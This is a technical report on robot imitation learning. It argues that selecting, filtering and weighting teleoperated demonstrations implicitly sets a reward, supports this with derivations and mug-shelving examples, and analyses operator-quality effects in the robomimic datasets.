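# Choosing and Filtering Robot Demonstrations as a Way of Specifying the Task

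## Learning from demonstrations and the points at which data are chosen

Imitation learning methods train robots on recordings of people doing a task. For robot arms and humanoids, many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example by moving a matching pair of lightweight arms or by wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding a controller in each hand. A computer records the robot's camera images, joint-sensor readings and movements. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the main advantage of teleoperation is that the data come from the same robot that will later act, so they match what it can physically do. The main drawback is that teleoperation is expensive.

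A demonstration, or episode, is one recorded attempt from start to end. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, each episode contains the controller commands, the robot's measured state and colour images from its own viewpoint. A simulated episode ends when a programmed success condition is met. On the physical robot, the operator ends the episode when they judge the task complete, so the recording reflects a human opinion about what counts as "done" before anyone filters the data.

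The policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next, nowadays usually a large neural network. Behaviour cloning fits it by ordinary supervised learning. The network receives an observation from the recordings and predicts the operator's action, and training adjusts it to shrink the error. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the basic loss, which for observations and actions reads:

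L(θ) = − Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the observation in frame i, aᵢ is the action the operator took, and π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy, with adjustable weights θ, gives to that action. Minimising L means maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions. The loss for a frame is 0.69 if the policy gives the operator's action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

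A dataset might contain 1,000 recordings of people using a robot to put a mug on a shelf. At one moment, with the same camera view in every recording, the operator lifts the mug straight up in 600 of them and sets it down to get a better grip in the other 400. If p is the probability the policy gives to lifting, the loss at this moment is −600 log p − 400 log(1 − p). It is smallest where 600/p = 400/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.6. A perfectly fitted policy therefore regrasps the mug 40 percent of the time in this situation, because the operators did, whether or not regrasping is a good idea.

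*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a standard survey, lists a quadratic loss as well as the log loss. In the mug example, a quadratic loss would pull the prediction towards the average of the two movements, which may match neither. Newer policies mostly avoid this. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into a one-second stretch of joint positions. Like the log loss, flow matching aims to reproduce the whole spread of recorded actions, so the mix of behaviours in the data still matters.

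### Why imitation seems to need no reward

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, where the robot learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, a formula that scores what it does. Rewards are difficult and laborious to write. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that optimisation can exploit a reward function in ways its designer did not want. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot made no progress when it was rewarded only for overall success. When it also earned points for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. When the researchers supplied 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

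Demonstrations in that experiment helped a robot that was still learning by trial and error. Behaviour cloning drops the reward altogether, which is why *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) can credit imitation with avoiding "costly reward design". Reward inference, which *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes, falls between the two. It works out from the demonstrations what reward the demonstrator was trying to optimise, then trains the robot on that reward. Unlike behaviour cloning, this at least produces a reward that an engineer can inspect.

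The argument is sound with respect to the loss L, but L is a sum over a dataset, and somebody chooses what goes into that dataset.

### How much data, and at what price

Those decisions now apply to very large collections of recordings. ABC-130K, the largest open teleoperation dataset, has 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours. Allshire and colleagues released it in June 2026. Private collections are far bigger. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports more than 200,000 collection hours across more than 20,000 tasks. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that China has over 40 state-owned collection sites (*The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley*, 2026).

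Prices are much less certain. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate that the labour for one usable hour of data costs about $290 in North America, with a range of $190 to $520. The estimate is rough, relies partly on a vendor's breakdown, and comes from people proposing a cheaper simulated substitute. For China, they obtained a full-service quote of about $117 an hour, which is within the range of 500 to 1,000 yuan that *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) takes from secondary sources. Encord, a San Francisco company that sells such data, charges up to $1,000 an hour. Prices are high partly because an hour of work yields much less than an hour of data. In the cost model of *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation takes two people and produces about 14 minutes of demonstration per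 person-hour.

Buyers also pay for discarded demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues assume that a collector discards a quarter of all episodes. Video of people doing chores by hand is easier to gather, and one company receives more than 160,000 hours of it a month. But in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang (2026) quotes the founder of another firm who finds only about half of the footage usable. This report is concerned with the standard by which footage is judged usable.

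### The choices behind one dataset

Suppose a company wants the mug-shelving robot for real, and follow its recordings from the first session to the finished policy.

The first choice is who operates the robot, and operators differ a lot. In ABC-130K's recordings of t-shirt folding, the operator with the most data averaged 59 seconds an episode, while another averaged 205 seconds and folded less well. The slower operator contributed 226 episodes to the other's 1,183, which is 16 percent of the pair's episodes but about 40 percent of their recorded time. A training run that draws frames uniformly would therefore give the slower style a lot of weight without anyone having decided to. Equipment also affects the recordings. When the Maniformer team moved control of the robot's waist, base and head off the hand controllers, the median time for one fetch-and-place task fell from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds.

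The *instructions* to operators are the next point at which data are chosen. The mug company might tell operators to use the nearer arm and leave the handle pointing right. Allshire and colleagues did something like this for folding cardboard boxes. Different people folded in different ways, which made the data hard to fit. The team then collected ten more hours under a stricter operating procedure, and those hours contained only the prescribed way of folding. The policy's success rate rose from zero to 24 percent, which is still poor.

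*Acceptance* is the decision, made after each attempt, whether to keep the recording. An Encord operator who pours coffee by controlling a robot told the *Los Angeles Times* that he deletes the recording when he spills, and that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds make an episode bad data. Other filters reject very little. *Visible Touch* (2026) kept 397 of 400 demonstrations and rejected three in which the operator paused at length and never carried out the motion.

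*Trimming* removes frames from an accepted episode. To tidy the recordings, an engineer at the mug company cuts the idle seconds at the start and the fumbling at the end. If the cut also removes the frames in which operators nudge a mug back from the edge of the shelf, the remaining recordings never show an operator responding to a mug near the edge.

A thousand mug episodes are too few to train a large network, so the company adds other people's data and sets the *mixture weights*, the share of training examples drawn from each source. These weights need not be proportional to the amount of data in each source. *MM-ABC* (2026), which pools 5,166 cleaned hours from 12 datasets, charts the sampling probabilities separately from the hours. The demonstrators in the added data may place mugs quite differently from the company's own operators.

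The *fine-tuning subset* is chosen last and is a smaller set for the final stage of training. For sorting LEGO bricks, *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) took the first 500 of 4,458 ABC-130K episodes in order of their identification codes, which is in effect a random draw and favours no particular behaviour. For folding t-shirts, Allshire and colleagues kept only the later half of each operator's episodes, reasoning that people get better with practice. This selection favours practised execution, along with anything else that changed as the operators gained experience.

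### Filtering, weighting and quality conditioning

Curation covers which demonstrations, or parts of them, a policy trains on and how much each counts. Once the demonstrations are recorded, there are three main ways to act on a judgement about them. For example, the mug company might prefer the direct lift to the regrasp.

*Filtering* keeps some demonstrations and discards the rest. When the company deletes the 400 regrasping episodes, a policy that fits the remaining data perfectly never regrasps at that moment. The deletion also removes whatever else those episodes contained, such as unusual mugs or a slippery handle, from the training data.

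*Weighting* keeps every demonstration but lets some count more. The loss becomes − Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of frame i, and filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. If direct lifts count three times, they total 1,800 against 400 for regrasps, and the policy regrasps about 18 percent of the time. Allshire and colleagues used weighting after they ran their box-folding policy and had operators take over wherever it struggled. In the next round of training, 10 percent of the examples came from these takeovers, 10 percent from the rest of the same episodes, and 80 percent from older data. Takeovers made up about 30 percent of the new recordings in the first round and 15 percent in the second, so each takeover frame counted about 2.3 times as much as a frame from the rest of the same episodes in the first round, and 5.7 times as much in the second.

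*Quality conditioning* also keeps every episode, but adds a quality label q to the policy's input, so the loss is − Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ, qᵢ). The company labels each episode "direct" or "regrasp", trains on all 1,000, and supplies the label "direct" at run time. If the policy fits the data well, the robot lifts directly, as it would after filtering, but it has also learned what mugs and shelves look like from the 400 episodes that filtering would remove. The company can also change the label at run time without retraining the policy.

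Allshire and colleagues compared the first and third of these on t-shirts, using the operator's identity in place of a quality label. They tested each condition with ten rollouts, or runs of the trained policy on the robot. A policy trained on all operators without labels completed the task in four rollouts, and one trained only on the 59-second operator completed it in two. A policy trained on all operators with identities attached completed it in eight when the prompt named the 59-second operator and in five when it named the 205-second one. Ten rollouts are too few to separate two completions from four, but the difference between two and eight is harder to attribute to luck. The filtered policy did worse, apparently because it had so little data to learn from. It had only 19.5 hours of t-shirt data and began to overfit, so the team stopped its training early.

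### The implicit objective, and what is hidden about it

An implicit objective is a reward inferred by comparing the original recordings with the curated ones. The curated behaviour is the best way to earn a high reward, given a penalty for departing from the original data. For the company that deleted its regrasps, regrasping would receive a very low reward, although nobody at the company wrote that reward down. The next section derives it.

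A criterion for choosing recordings can be public while its role in setting the robot's objective stays hidden. The coffee operator's rule about mistakes appeared in a newspaper, and Allshire and colleagues explain in an appendix why they kept the later episodes. China's first quality standard for datasets of this kind, which took effect on 1 November 2026, has eight dimensions that run from completeness to security. But people apply these criteria to recordings and describe the work as data preparation, so an engineer who looked for the robot's objective would find only L, which is the same whatever the company deleted. In the t-shirt rollouts, the robot prompted with the faster operator's identity often went back to flatten a shirt it had half folded. Allshire and colleagues link this to that operator's stricter standard for moving on to the next step, which existed only in the recordings.

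One suggestive result does not establish that choosing data determines part of a robot's objective. The next six cases cover different selection criteria, and for each we ask what the criterion favoured and whether the trained policy then did more of it. A case counts against the claim if a policy trained on the chosen data behaves no differently from one trained on all the data, or if a random subset of the same size would have done as well.

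## Why selecting demonstrations works like setting a reward

The mug-shelving company can get a faster robot by writing a reward for speed and letting the robot learn by trial and error, or by training it to imitate the company's recordings, giving more weight to the fast ones. If the reward includes a penalty for departing from the recordings, both methods lead to the same behaviour, at least when the policy fits its data perfectly and the environment is deterministic. The two-step proof gives the exact reward that corresponds to any set of weights.

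### From weights to a reward

Let τ stand for a whole demonstration, with every observation and action from start to end, and let p(τ) be the probability of τ in the original data. Curation gives each demonstration a weight w(τ) of zero or more. The weighted cloning loss, as an average over the data, is:

L_w(θ) = − E_p[ w(τ) log π_θ(τ) ]

E_p is the average over demonstrations drawn from p, and π_θ(τ) is the probability that a robot running the policy produces τ. This probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Training cannot change the terms for the world's responses, so we can drop them, leaving the usual sum of log π_θ(a | o) over frames.

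The first step is to build the weights into the data by defining a new distribution:

p_w(τ) = p(τ) w(τ) / Z, where Z = E_p[ w(τ) ]

Z is the average weight, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. L_w equals Z times the cross-entropy between p_w and the policy's distribution, which is smallest when the two match, so a perfectly fitted policy produces p_w. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about language models in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. If an engineer drops the failed answers and weights the rest by their reward, training pulls the model towards a distribution proportional to the old one times the reward.

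The second step finds a reward for which p_w is the best possible distribution. Suppose a robot could produce any distribution q over demonstrations, and that it earned a reward for each one but paid a penalty for departing from the original data. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ)], which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If the reward is log w(τ), then reward minus penalty comes to:

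E_q[log w(τ)] − KL(q‖p)
= E_q[log p(τ) + log w(τ) − log q(τ)]
= E_q[log Z + log p_w(τ) − log q(τ)]
= log Z − KL(q‖p_w)

log Z is the same for every q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best q is p_w. Weighted cloning produces exactly this distribution, so choosing the weights w implicitly sets the reward to log w.

An engineer can also start from a reward and calculate the weights. For a reward r and a penalty of β·KL(q‖p), the weight is w = exp(r/β). If r is the number of seconds an operator saves and β is 10, a demonstration 11 seconds quicker than another gets about three times the weight. A smaller β favours the quickest demonstrations more strongly. The weights determine only the ratio r/β, and multiplying them all by the same number adds a constant to every reward, which leaves the optimal q unchanged.

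A filter gives each kept demonstration a reward of log 1, which is 0, and each discarded one a reward of log 0, which is minus infinity. The penalty at the optimum is log(1/c), where c is the share of demonstrations kept, so it is 0.69 when half are kept and 2.3 when a tenth are kept. If the company discards half its recordings at random, however, every kind of behaviour has the same average weight, so the reward does not favour any of them.

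Cloning never actively pushes the policy away from discarded behaviour, even though discarding corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. An algorithm that gives failures a reward of −1 does push the policy away from them. Le Roux and colleagues explain that such an algorithm can improve its score without limit by driving the probability of a single failure towards zero, which eventually wrecks the model. Discarding failures keeps training stable, but the network gets no examples of what to avoid, so a policy that generalises poorly may still fumble a mug even if every fumble was removed from the data.

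### A worked example

Suppose the company has 100 recordings, and in every one the mug ends up on the shelf. A glass stands near the most direct path. Sixty of the placements are fast, and 45 of those brush the glass. The other 40 are slow, and 4 of them brush it. A policy that faithfully copies all 100 recordings will brush the glass 49 percent of the time.

| What the company does | Fast placements | Placements that brush the glass | Implied reward |
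|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 | 60% | 49% | The same for all |
| Keeps 50 at random | 60% on average | 49% on average | The same for all |
| Counts fast episodes three times | 82% | 63% | log 3 for each fast episode |
| Keeps the fastest 50 | 100% | About 75% | Minus infinity for the rest |
| Deletes every episode that brushes the glass | 29% | 0% | Minus infinity for brushing |

With triple weight, the 60 fast episodes count as 180, of which 135 brush the glass. The 40 slow episodes include 4 that do, so the total is 139 out of 220, or 63 percent. The 75 percent figure is based on the assumption that brushing is as common among the fastest 50 placements as among all 60 fast ones.

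The penalty explains why triple weighting stops at 82 percent fast placements. If the robot keeps the mix at 60 percent fast, its reward is 0.6 × log 3, or 0.66, and there is no penalty. At 82 percent, its reward minus the penalty is 0.79. If it is always fast, its reward is log 3, or 1.10, but the penalty is 0.51. That leaves 0.59, which is less than it would get by keeping the original mix.

The company's rule depends only on speed, but it also implicitly rewards brushing the glass. Episodes that brush the glass have an average weight of 2.84, compared with 1.59 for episodes that avoid it. Someone who recorded only whether each placement touched the glass would take the natural logarithm of the ratio of these weights and calculate that the company had set a reward of 0.58 for touching it.

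### Reward-weighted regression

Researchers originally used weighting to maximise a reward they already had. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed when an older learning procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward. Their proof treats the procedure as a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the idea to robot control and named it reward-weighted regression. They considered only problems in which the reward arrives immediately after each action, according to *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021).

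Reward-weighted regression is behaviour cloning on the robot's own attempts, with each action weighted by the reward it led to. The robot acts, an engineer refits the policy to the weighted actions, and the cycle repeats. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that this cycle converges to an optimal policy if all rewards are positive and the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

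Human demonstrations are usually reweighted only once, so the shift toward the preferred behavior is partial. Suppose the robot makes the company's next hundred placements itself, and the company again counts the fast ones three times. The share of fast placements rises from 60 percent to 82. If the company does the same with each new batch, the share rises to 93 percent and then 98, so a mild preference becomes nearly absolute, and the share of placements that brush the glass approaches 75 percent.

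### The lower bound

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) reaches a related result with no explicit penalty. "Supervised fine-tuning" is what language-model researchers call behaviour cloning when it starts from an already trained model. The paper gives each trajectory a sparse reward R(τ), which is 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 if not. The reinforcement learning objective is the policy's average reward, J(θ) = E_{π_θ}[R(τ)], which is the probability that a run of the policy would pass the filter. The paper proves that cloning the filtered data maximises a lower bound on J. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof line by line.

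The company has recordings of its operators and none of the policy, so the proof begins with importance sampling, which rewrites an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another:

J(θ) = E_p[ u(τ) R(τ) ], where u(τ) = π_θ(τ) / p(τ)

This works only if the policy never does anything that has zero probability in the original data. The proof then uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u and is an equality only at u = 1. Since R is never negative, multiplying by it preserves the inequality:

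J(θ) ≥ E_p[ R(τ) (1 + log π_θ(τ) − log p(τ)) ]

Only log π_θ(τ) depends on the policy. The other terms make up a constant C, and because R is 0 for everything the filter discards, the average runs over the kept data:

J(θ) ≥ c · E_kept[ log π_θ(τ) ] + C

Here c is again the share of demonstrations kept, and the average on the right is the negative of the cloning loss. Reducing the loss on the filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on J. Both papers omit C when they state the result. This doesn't affect training, but the bound's value depends on C.

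The bound is exact when the policy matches the original data, because u is then 1 everywhere. It loosens as the policy moves away from that data, and the guarantee is weakest when selection is strict. If the company keeps half its recordings, J and the bound both start at 0.5. After perfect training in an environment without randomness, every run would pass the filter, so J would rise to 1, but the bound would rise only to 0.85. If the company keeps a tenth, J would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the bound from 0.1 to 0.33.

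When the data come from the current policy, selecting examples is equivalent to setting a reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that a training step on a language model's own valid outputs points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. The two steps differ only in size, by a factor equal to the share of outputs that are valid. Human demonstrations never come from the current policy, so the equivalent REINFORCE step for them also includes importance weights.

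The lower bound uses w as the reward, while the earlier derivation uses log w. The two rank behaviours identically but have different optima. If w is 3 for a fast placement and 1 for a slow one, the policy that maximises average w always places fast. Weighted cloning produces 82 percent fast placements, which is the optimum for log w with the KL penalty. The log version more accurately describes what cloning does, while the lower bound explains why cloning helps with the reward someone may have intended.

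Qin and Springenberg also tested curation on recorded data from simulated robots. For a one-legged hopper with recordings of mixed quality, cloning everything scored 18.1, and cloning only the top tenth by total reward scored 75.9. The same selection raised a two-legged walker's score from 26.0 to 62.5, but a running robot's only from 36.6 to 40.6. These baseline figures come from earlier work. Their own quality-weighted version includes each trajectory in the top tenth once, those in the top 5 percent twice and those in the top 2 percent three times. Under the first derivation, these copies correspond to rewards of 0, log 2 and log 3. Compared with unweighted fine-tuning on the best trajectories, the weighting raised the hopper's score from 79.0 to 84.9 and the walker's from 58.8 to 66.2, which are modest gains given how much the scores varied between runs.

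### The argument by premises

The mathematics covers only part of the claim that choosing demonstrations sets part of a robot's objective. The full argument has four premises:

1. Demonstrations of the same task differ in ways that matter.
2. The policy reproduces those differences in proportion to their weight.
3. Neither the data nor the task description fixes the selection criterion, so someone chooses it.
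4. People rarely state the criterion as an objective.

If all four hold, whoever chooses the criterion decides part of what the robot will favour, usually without describing the choice that way.

The first premise is the easiest to support. The two t-shirt folders in ABC-130K, for example, differed in both speed and quality.

The theory behind the second premise comes from Qin and Springenberg and from Le Roux and colleagues, but real policies can fall short of it, one reason being a lack of data. In a simulated kitchen, a policy that Qin and Springenberg cloned from a full set of successful recordings scored 62.5. One cloned from only the best 5 percent scored 28.9, although the selection favoured better behaviour. When they trained first on a broader dataset and then on the selected recordings, the score was 45.6. This drop in performance is one reason some teams keep all their recordings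 and attach advantage labels, which estimate how much better an action was than usual. How faithfully policies copy pauses and detours also has to be tested.

The second premise also depends on the loss. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes a one-line change for language models that scales the loss on each token, or piece of text, by the probability the model already gives it. In the earlier example of 600 direct lifts and 400 regrasps, training with this change would maximize 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), where p is the probability of lifting directly. This expression is highest at p = 1, so the robot would always lift directly. Zhu and colleagues report a similar tendency in language models, where training concentrates on a shrinking subset of the examples. With such a loss, curation matters mainly when it changes which behaviour is more common.

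The mug table illustrates the third premise. All 100 recordings satisfy the instruction to put the mug on the shelf, and the instruction does not determine which row of the table the company should choose. Qin and Springenberg take the criterion as given. Their proof works for any score that separates good data from bad, and they mention human-assigned labels as one natural source. Their interest is in better training, and they do not argue that the choice of score is open or that people leave it unstated, so only part of the argument is theirs.

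The fourth premise is about how people describe their work, so no theorem can support it. The t-shirt team presented its preference for later episodes as a choice about data, which fits the premise. A team that published its criterion as a statement of what the robot should prefer would be a counterexample.

### Objections

Removing what many engineers would call noise can change the behaviour a robot learns. Calling a difference noise means judging that it does not matter, and that judgement can be wrong. If corrupted files are equally common among all kinds of demonstration, deleting them favours no behaviour. But suppose the company's recording software corrupts 10 percent of fast episodes and 30 percent of slow ones, because slow episodes produce longer files. Deleting the corrupted files leaves about 54 fast episodes and 28 slow ones, and the share that brush the glass rises from 49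 to 53 percent. The implied reward for speed is log(0.9/0.7), or 0.25, so the engineer has shifted the robot towards speed without having any opinion about it.

Curation can add preferences that a written success test leaves out when many recordings pass the test and the company must still choose among them. In the mug example, the success test is the same in every row, but the share of placements that brush the glass ranges from 0 to about 75 percent. The objection that curation merely serves an existing test is correct when the filter is the test. Qin and Springenberg selected simulated trajectories by the benchmark's own reward and then scored the policies on the same reward, so their selection added no preference beyond the choice of cut-off.

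Selection also cannot add behaviour that is absent from the data. If p(τ) is zero, then p_w(τ) is zero for any weight, so if no operator ever used the left arm, no weighting will put the left arm in the target distribution. A reward with a KL penalty has the same limit, because the penalty is infinite for anything with zero probability in the original data. Even granting this objection, curation can still set part of the objective. The first recordings matter a great deal, however, because they determine which behaviours are available to select. The company can stop its robot brushing the glass by deleting recordings only because 51 placements avoided it.

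Once the original data and the penalty are fixed, the selection determines the implicit reward for each demonstration up to a constant. Calling this reward *the* implicit objective may still seem arbitrary, because many rewards imply the same selection. *GFT* (2026) interprets ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for matching the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, weighted by 1/π, which grows as the match becomes less likely. That interpretation is as legitimate as the one based on log w, but it describes cloning in general, and its formula stays the same whichever demonstrations the company deletes. The implicit objective isolates what the curation changed.

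Different selection criteria can produce the same reward. The fastest 50 placements might also be the 50 made by one operator, or the 50 recorded before lunch, and the policy's training data would be identical under all three criteria. An observer with both datasets can calculate that the company favoured those placements but can't tell why.

Selecting demonstrations by outcome also selects for luck, which causes a different problem. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original data contain equal numbers of pulls and the filter keeps only the rewarded ones. The left lever then never fails in the kept data, and right pulls outnumber left pulls by two to one. The cloned policy pulls left a third of the time and earns 5/6 on average, which is better than the original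 3/4 but worse than the 1 it could earn by always pulling right.

The lower bound explains why cloning does not find the best policy here. The best policy always pulls right, so it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the kept data. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the bound for this policy is minus infinity. Qin and Springenberg fix this with importance weights that shift towards actions the improving policy already makes likely, and their policy ends up always pulling right. They warn that the method can collapse onto a single action, which happens to be the correct one in this example.

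Here, luck weakens the implicit objective but doesn't remove it. The average weight of a left pull is 0.5 and that of a right pull is 1, so the implied rewards are log 0.5 and 0, and the policy still shifts towards the better lever. But the effect can disappear when the luck comes before the operator acts. If the fastest 50 placements were fast because the mug started close to the shelf, selecting them would not make the robot faster, since the policy doesn't control where mugs start. It would only leave fewer examples of distant mugs in the training data, and the robot might handle those mugs worse.

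An implicit objective describes which behaviour the selection favoured, and the description can be accurate even if the network contains nothing like a goal. The derivation does not show that the network represents speed or searches for new ways to achieve it. If the company moves the shelf, a robot that keeps learning by trial and error to finish faster may discover a new shortcut, whereas a cloned policy can generalise only from the recorded movements. The implicit objective is therefore a reasonable guide to the robot's behaviour in kitchens like the recorded ones, but a much poorer guide elsewhere.

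## "Better" and "worse" operators in the robomimic datasets

One way to choose demonstrations is to choose the people who record them. Robomimic, a public set of demonstrations and training code, lets researchers test this directly because its creators graded their operators. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe the data in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people used smartphones to control simulated robot arms while watching a video stream in a browser. For most tasks, each person recorded 50 demonstrations. The team labelled two experienced operators "better", two adequate ones "okay" and two inexperienced ones "worse".

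Each demonstration takes its operator's label, so all of a Worse operator's demonstrations are labeled Worse, however well they went. The robomimic documentation describes all 300 demonstrations in each of these datasets as successful, so the label doesn't indicate failure. In the Square task the robot fits a square nut over a rod, and in the Can task it moves a drink can into a smaller bin. The Worse operators were the slowest at both. An average Square demonstration lasted 9 seconds for the Better operators, 13 for the Okay ones and 18 for the Worse ones. For Can, the averages were 7, 9 and 15 seconds.

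In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues trained a separate recurrent policy, which keeps a memory of recent observations, on 100 demonstrations from each group. On Square, the success rate was 66 percent with the Better operators' data, 45 percent with the Okay operators' and 39 percent with the Worse operators'. On Can, the rates were 99, 95 and 92 percent. Adding the 100 Worse demonstrations to the 100 Better ones raised the recurrent policy's success rate on Square from 66 to 73 percent, but lowered the rate of a simpler policy without memory from 59 to 47 percent.

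In the appendix, the team calls demonstration length "a proxy for the quality of the dataset". They also used average lengths to set a 25-second time limit for testing policies on both tasks, so a rollout that put the nut on the rod after 26 seconds counted as a failure. Thirteen of the 100 Worse recordings of Square run past 25 seconds, and none of the Better ones do. A robot that copied the Worse operators perfectly could therefore fail the test up to 13 percent of the time, even though the operators completed the task in every recording.

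### How many Worse demonstrations equal one Better one

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured how much of the gap between the groups comes from the time limit. Their main experiment used the two Better and two Worse operators. They trained 768 policies on Square and 216 on Can, with at most 100 demonstrations each, and varied both the number of demonstrations and the share that came from the Worse operators. They ran each condition with 12 or 24 random seeds. Each policy then made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds, and the team recorded when each attempt first succeeded so they could score the same rollouts under any shorter time limit.

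They express the gap as a *data multiple*, the number of demonstrations a training set needs to match the success rate of an all-Better set, divided by the number in the all-Better set. On Square, with the 25-second limit, the multiple for an all-Worse set is 1.55, so it takes about 62 Worse demonstrations to match the success rate of 40 Better ones.

To calculate it, they convert each success rate s to log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), and plot this against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. They fit a straight line for each mix of operators and give all the lines the same slope, β. The all-Worse line then lies a constant distance to the right of the all-Better line:

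ln k = (z_Better − z_Worse) / β

Here k is the data multiple and each z is a group's average log-odds over the tested sizes. A constant distance on a logarithmic axis is a constant ratio, so k applies at every size. For one seed the distance is 0.73, so k is e^0.73, or 2.07, and each Worse demonstration is worth 0.48 of a Better one. The geometric mean of k over all 24 seeds is 1.55, with a 95 percent interval of 1.39 to 1.73.

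The common slope is a simplification, because the lines for the sets with Worse demonstrations were somewhat shallower. If the slopes were allowed to differ, the multiple would grow by 31 percent (interval 5 to 68 percent) between 12 and 100 demonstrations. A single multiple may therefore understate the gap at the larger sizes.

### How the time limit changes the gap

| Training set | 25 s | 40 s | 100 s | 200 s |
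|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, all Worse | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Square, half Better and half Worse | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Can, all Worse | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 1.58 |

On Square, most of the gap between the groups disappears when the robot has more time. Extending the limit from 25 to 100 seconds removes 75 percent of it, measured on the log scale. At 200 seconds the interval for the all-Worse multiple includes 1, which would mean no difference at all. The policies trained on 100 Square demonstrations show where the gap went:

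| Operators in the training set | Success within 25 s | Success within 100 s | Share of those successes after 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better only | 55% | 57% | 4% |
| Half Better and half Worse | 38% | 47% | 19% |
| Worse only | 35% | 52% | 33% |

Policies trained on Worse demonstrations were slow, much like the operators. Among successes with a single uninterrupted grasp, they took 1.95 times as long from grasp to placement as policies trained on Better demonstrations, while the ratio in the demonstrations was 1.74. About a fifth of the Worse operators' Square demonstrations include a second grasp, compared with 2 percent of the Better operators'. The policies copied this fumbling too, regrasping in 27 percent of attempts when trained on Worse demonstrations and 9 percent when trained on Better ones. These results directly support the premise that policies reproduce differences between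 demonstrations, though not in exact proportion.

The "Better" label refers to experience, but a team that keeps only those operators' Square demonstrations also selects for speed. Compared with the half-and-half set, which is close to a random selection from all four operators, filtering reduced the share of late successes from 19 percent to 4 percent, so the policy did follow the preference for speed set by the selection. The 25-second limit makes this preference hard to notice because it counts slow successes as failures, so a faster policy can look more competent.

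Even with a 100-second limit, the policies trained on Worse demonstrations achieved 26 percent fewer successes per unit of running time. This difference in speed would matter in a factory but perhaps not in a home. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting success at several time limits, or successes per unit of time, which would at least require a team to say how much it cares about speed.

On the Can task, the Worse operators also took about twice as long as the Better ones, and their policies finished late more often, but extending the time limit to 100 seconds removes only 24 percent of the gap. Most of the gap must therefore come from attempts that fail however long they run. Although the same people were labelled Worse on both tasks, the label mostly meant "slower" only on the other task.

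The Square result also held when Guo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing noise step by step. Trained on 100 Worse demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 62 percent of attempts within 25 seconds and 75 percent within 100 seconds. Trained on 100 Better demonstrations, it succeeded in 75 percent within 25 seconds and 76 percent within 100 seconds.

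Operators with the same label also differ from one another. Guo and colleagues trained policies on 40 Square demonstrations from each of the six operators and compared them with the average Better operator. The multiples were 0.92 and 1.09 for the two Better operators, 1.20 and 1.58 for the Okay ones, and 1.41 and 2.53 for the Worse ones. One Worse operator's demonstrations were apparently more useful than one Okay operator's, even though they produced slower policies. Three training runs per operator are too few to settle that order, but if it is right, a team filtering by label would discard the more useful demonstrations first. The labels also matter outside robomimic's own experiments because DemInf, a method for scoring individual demonstrations, is evaluated against them. A score that mostly tracked speed could look accurate on this test.

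### Why mixing operators costs extra

Suppose a demonstration had the same value whatever else was in the training set. On Square at 25 seconds, a Better demonstration would be worth 1 and a Worse one 1/1.55, or 0.65. The average value in a half-and-half set would be 0.82, so the set would need 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. Guo and colleagues call this the additive prediction, and for any share p of Worse demonstrations it is:

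1/k_add = (1 − p) + p/k(1)

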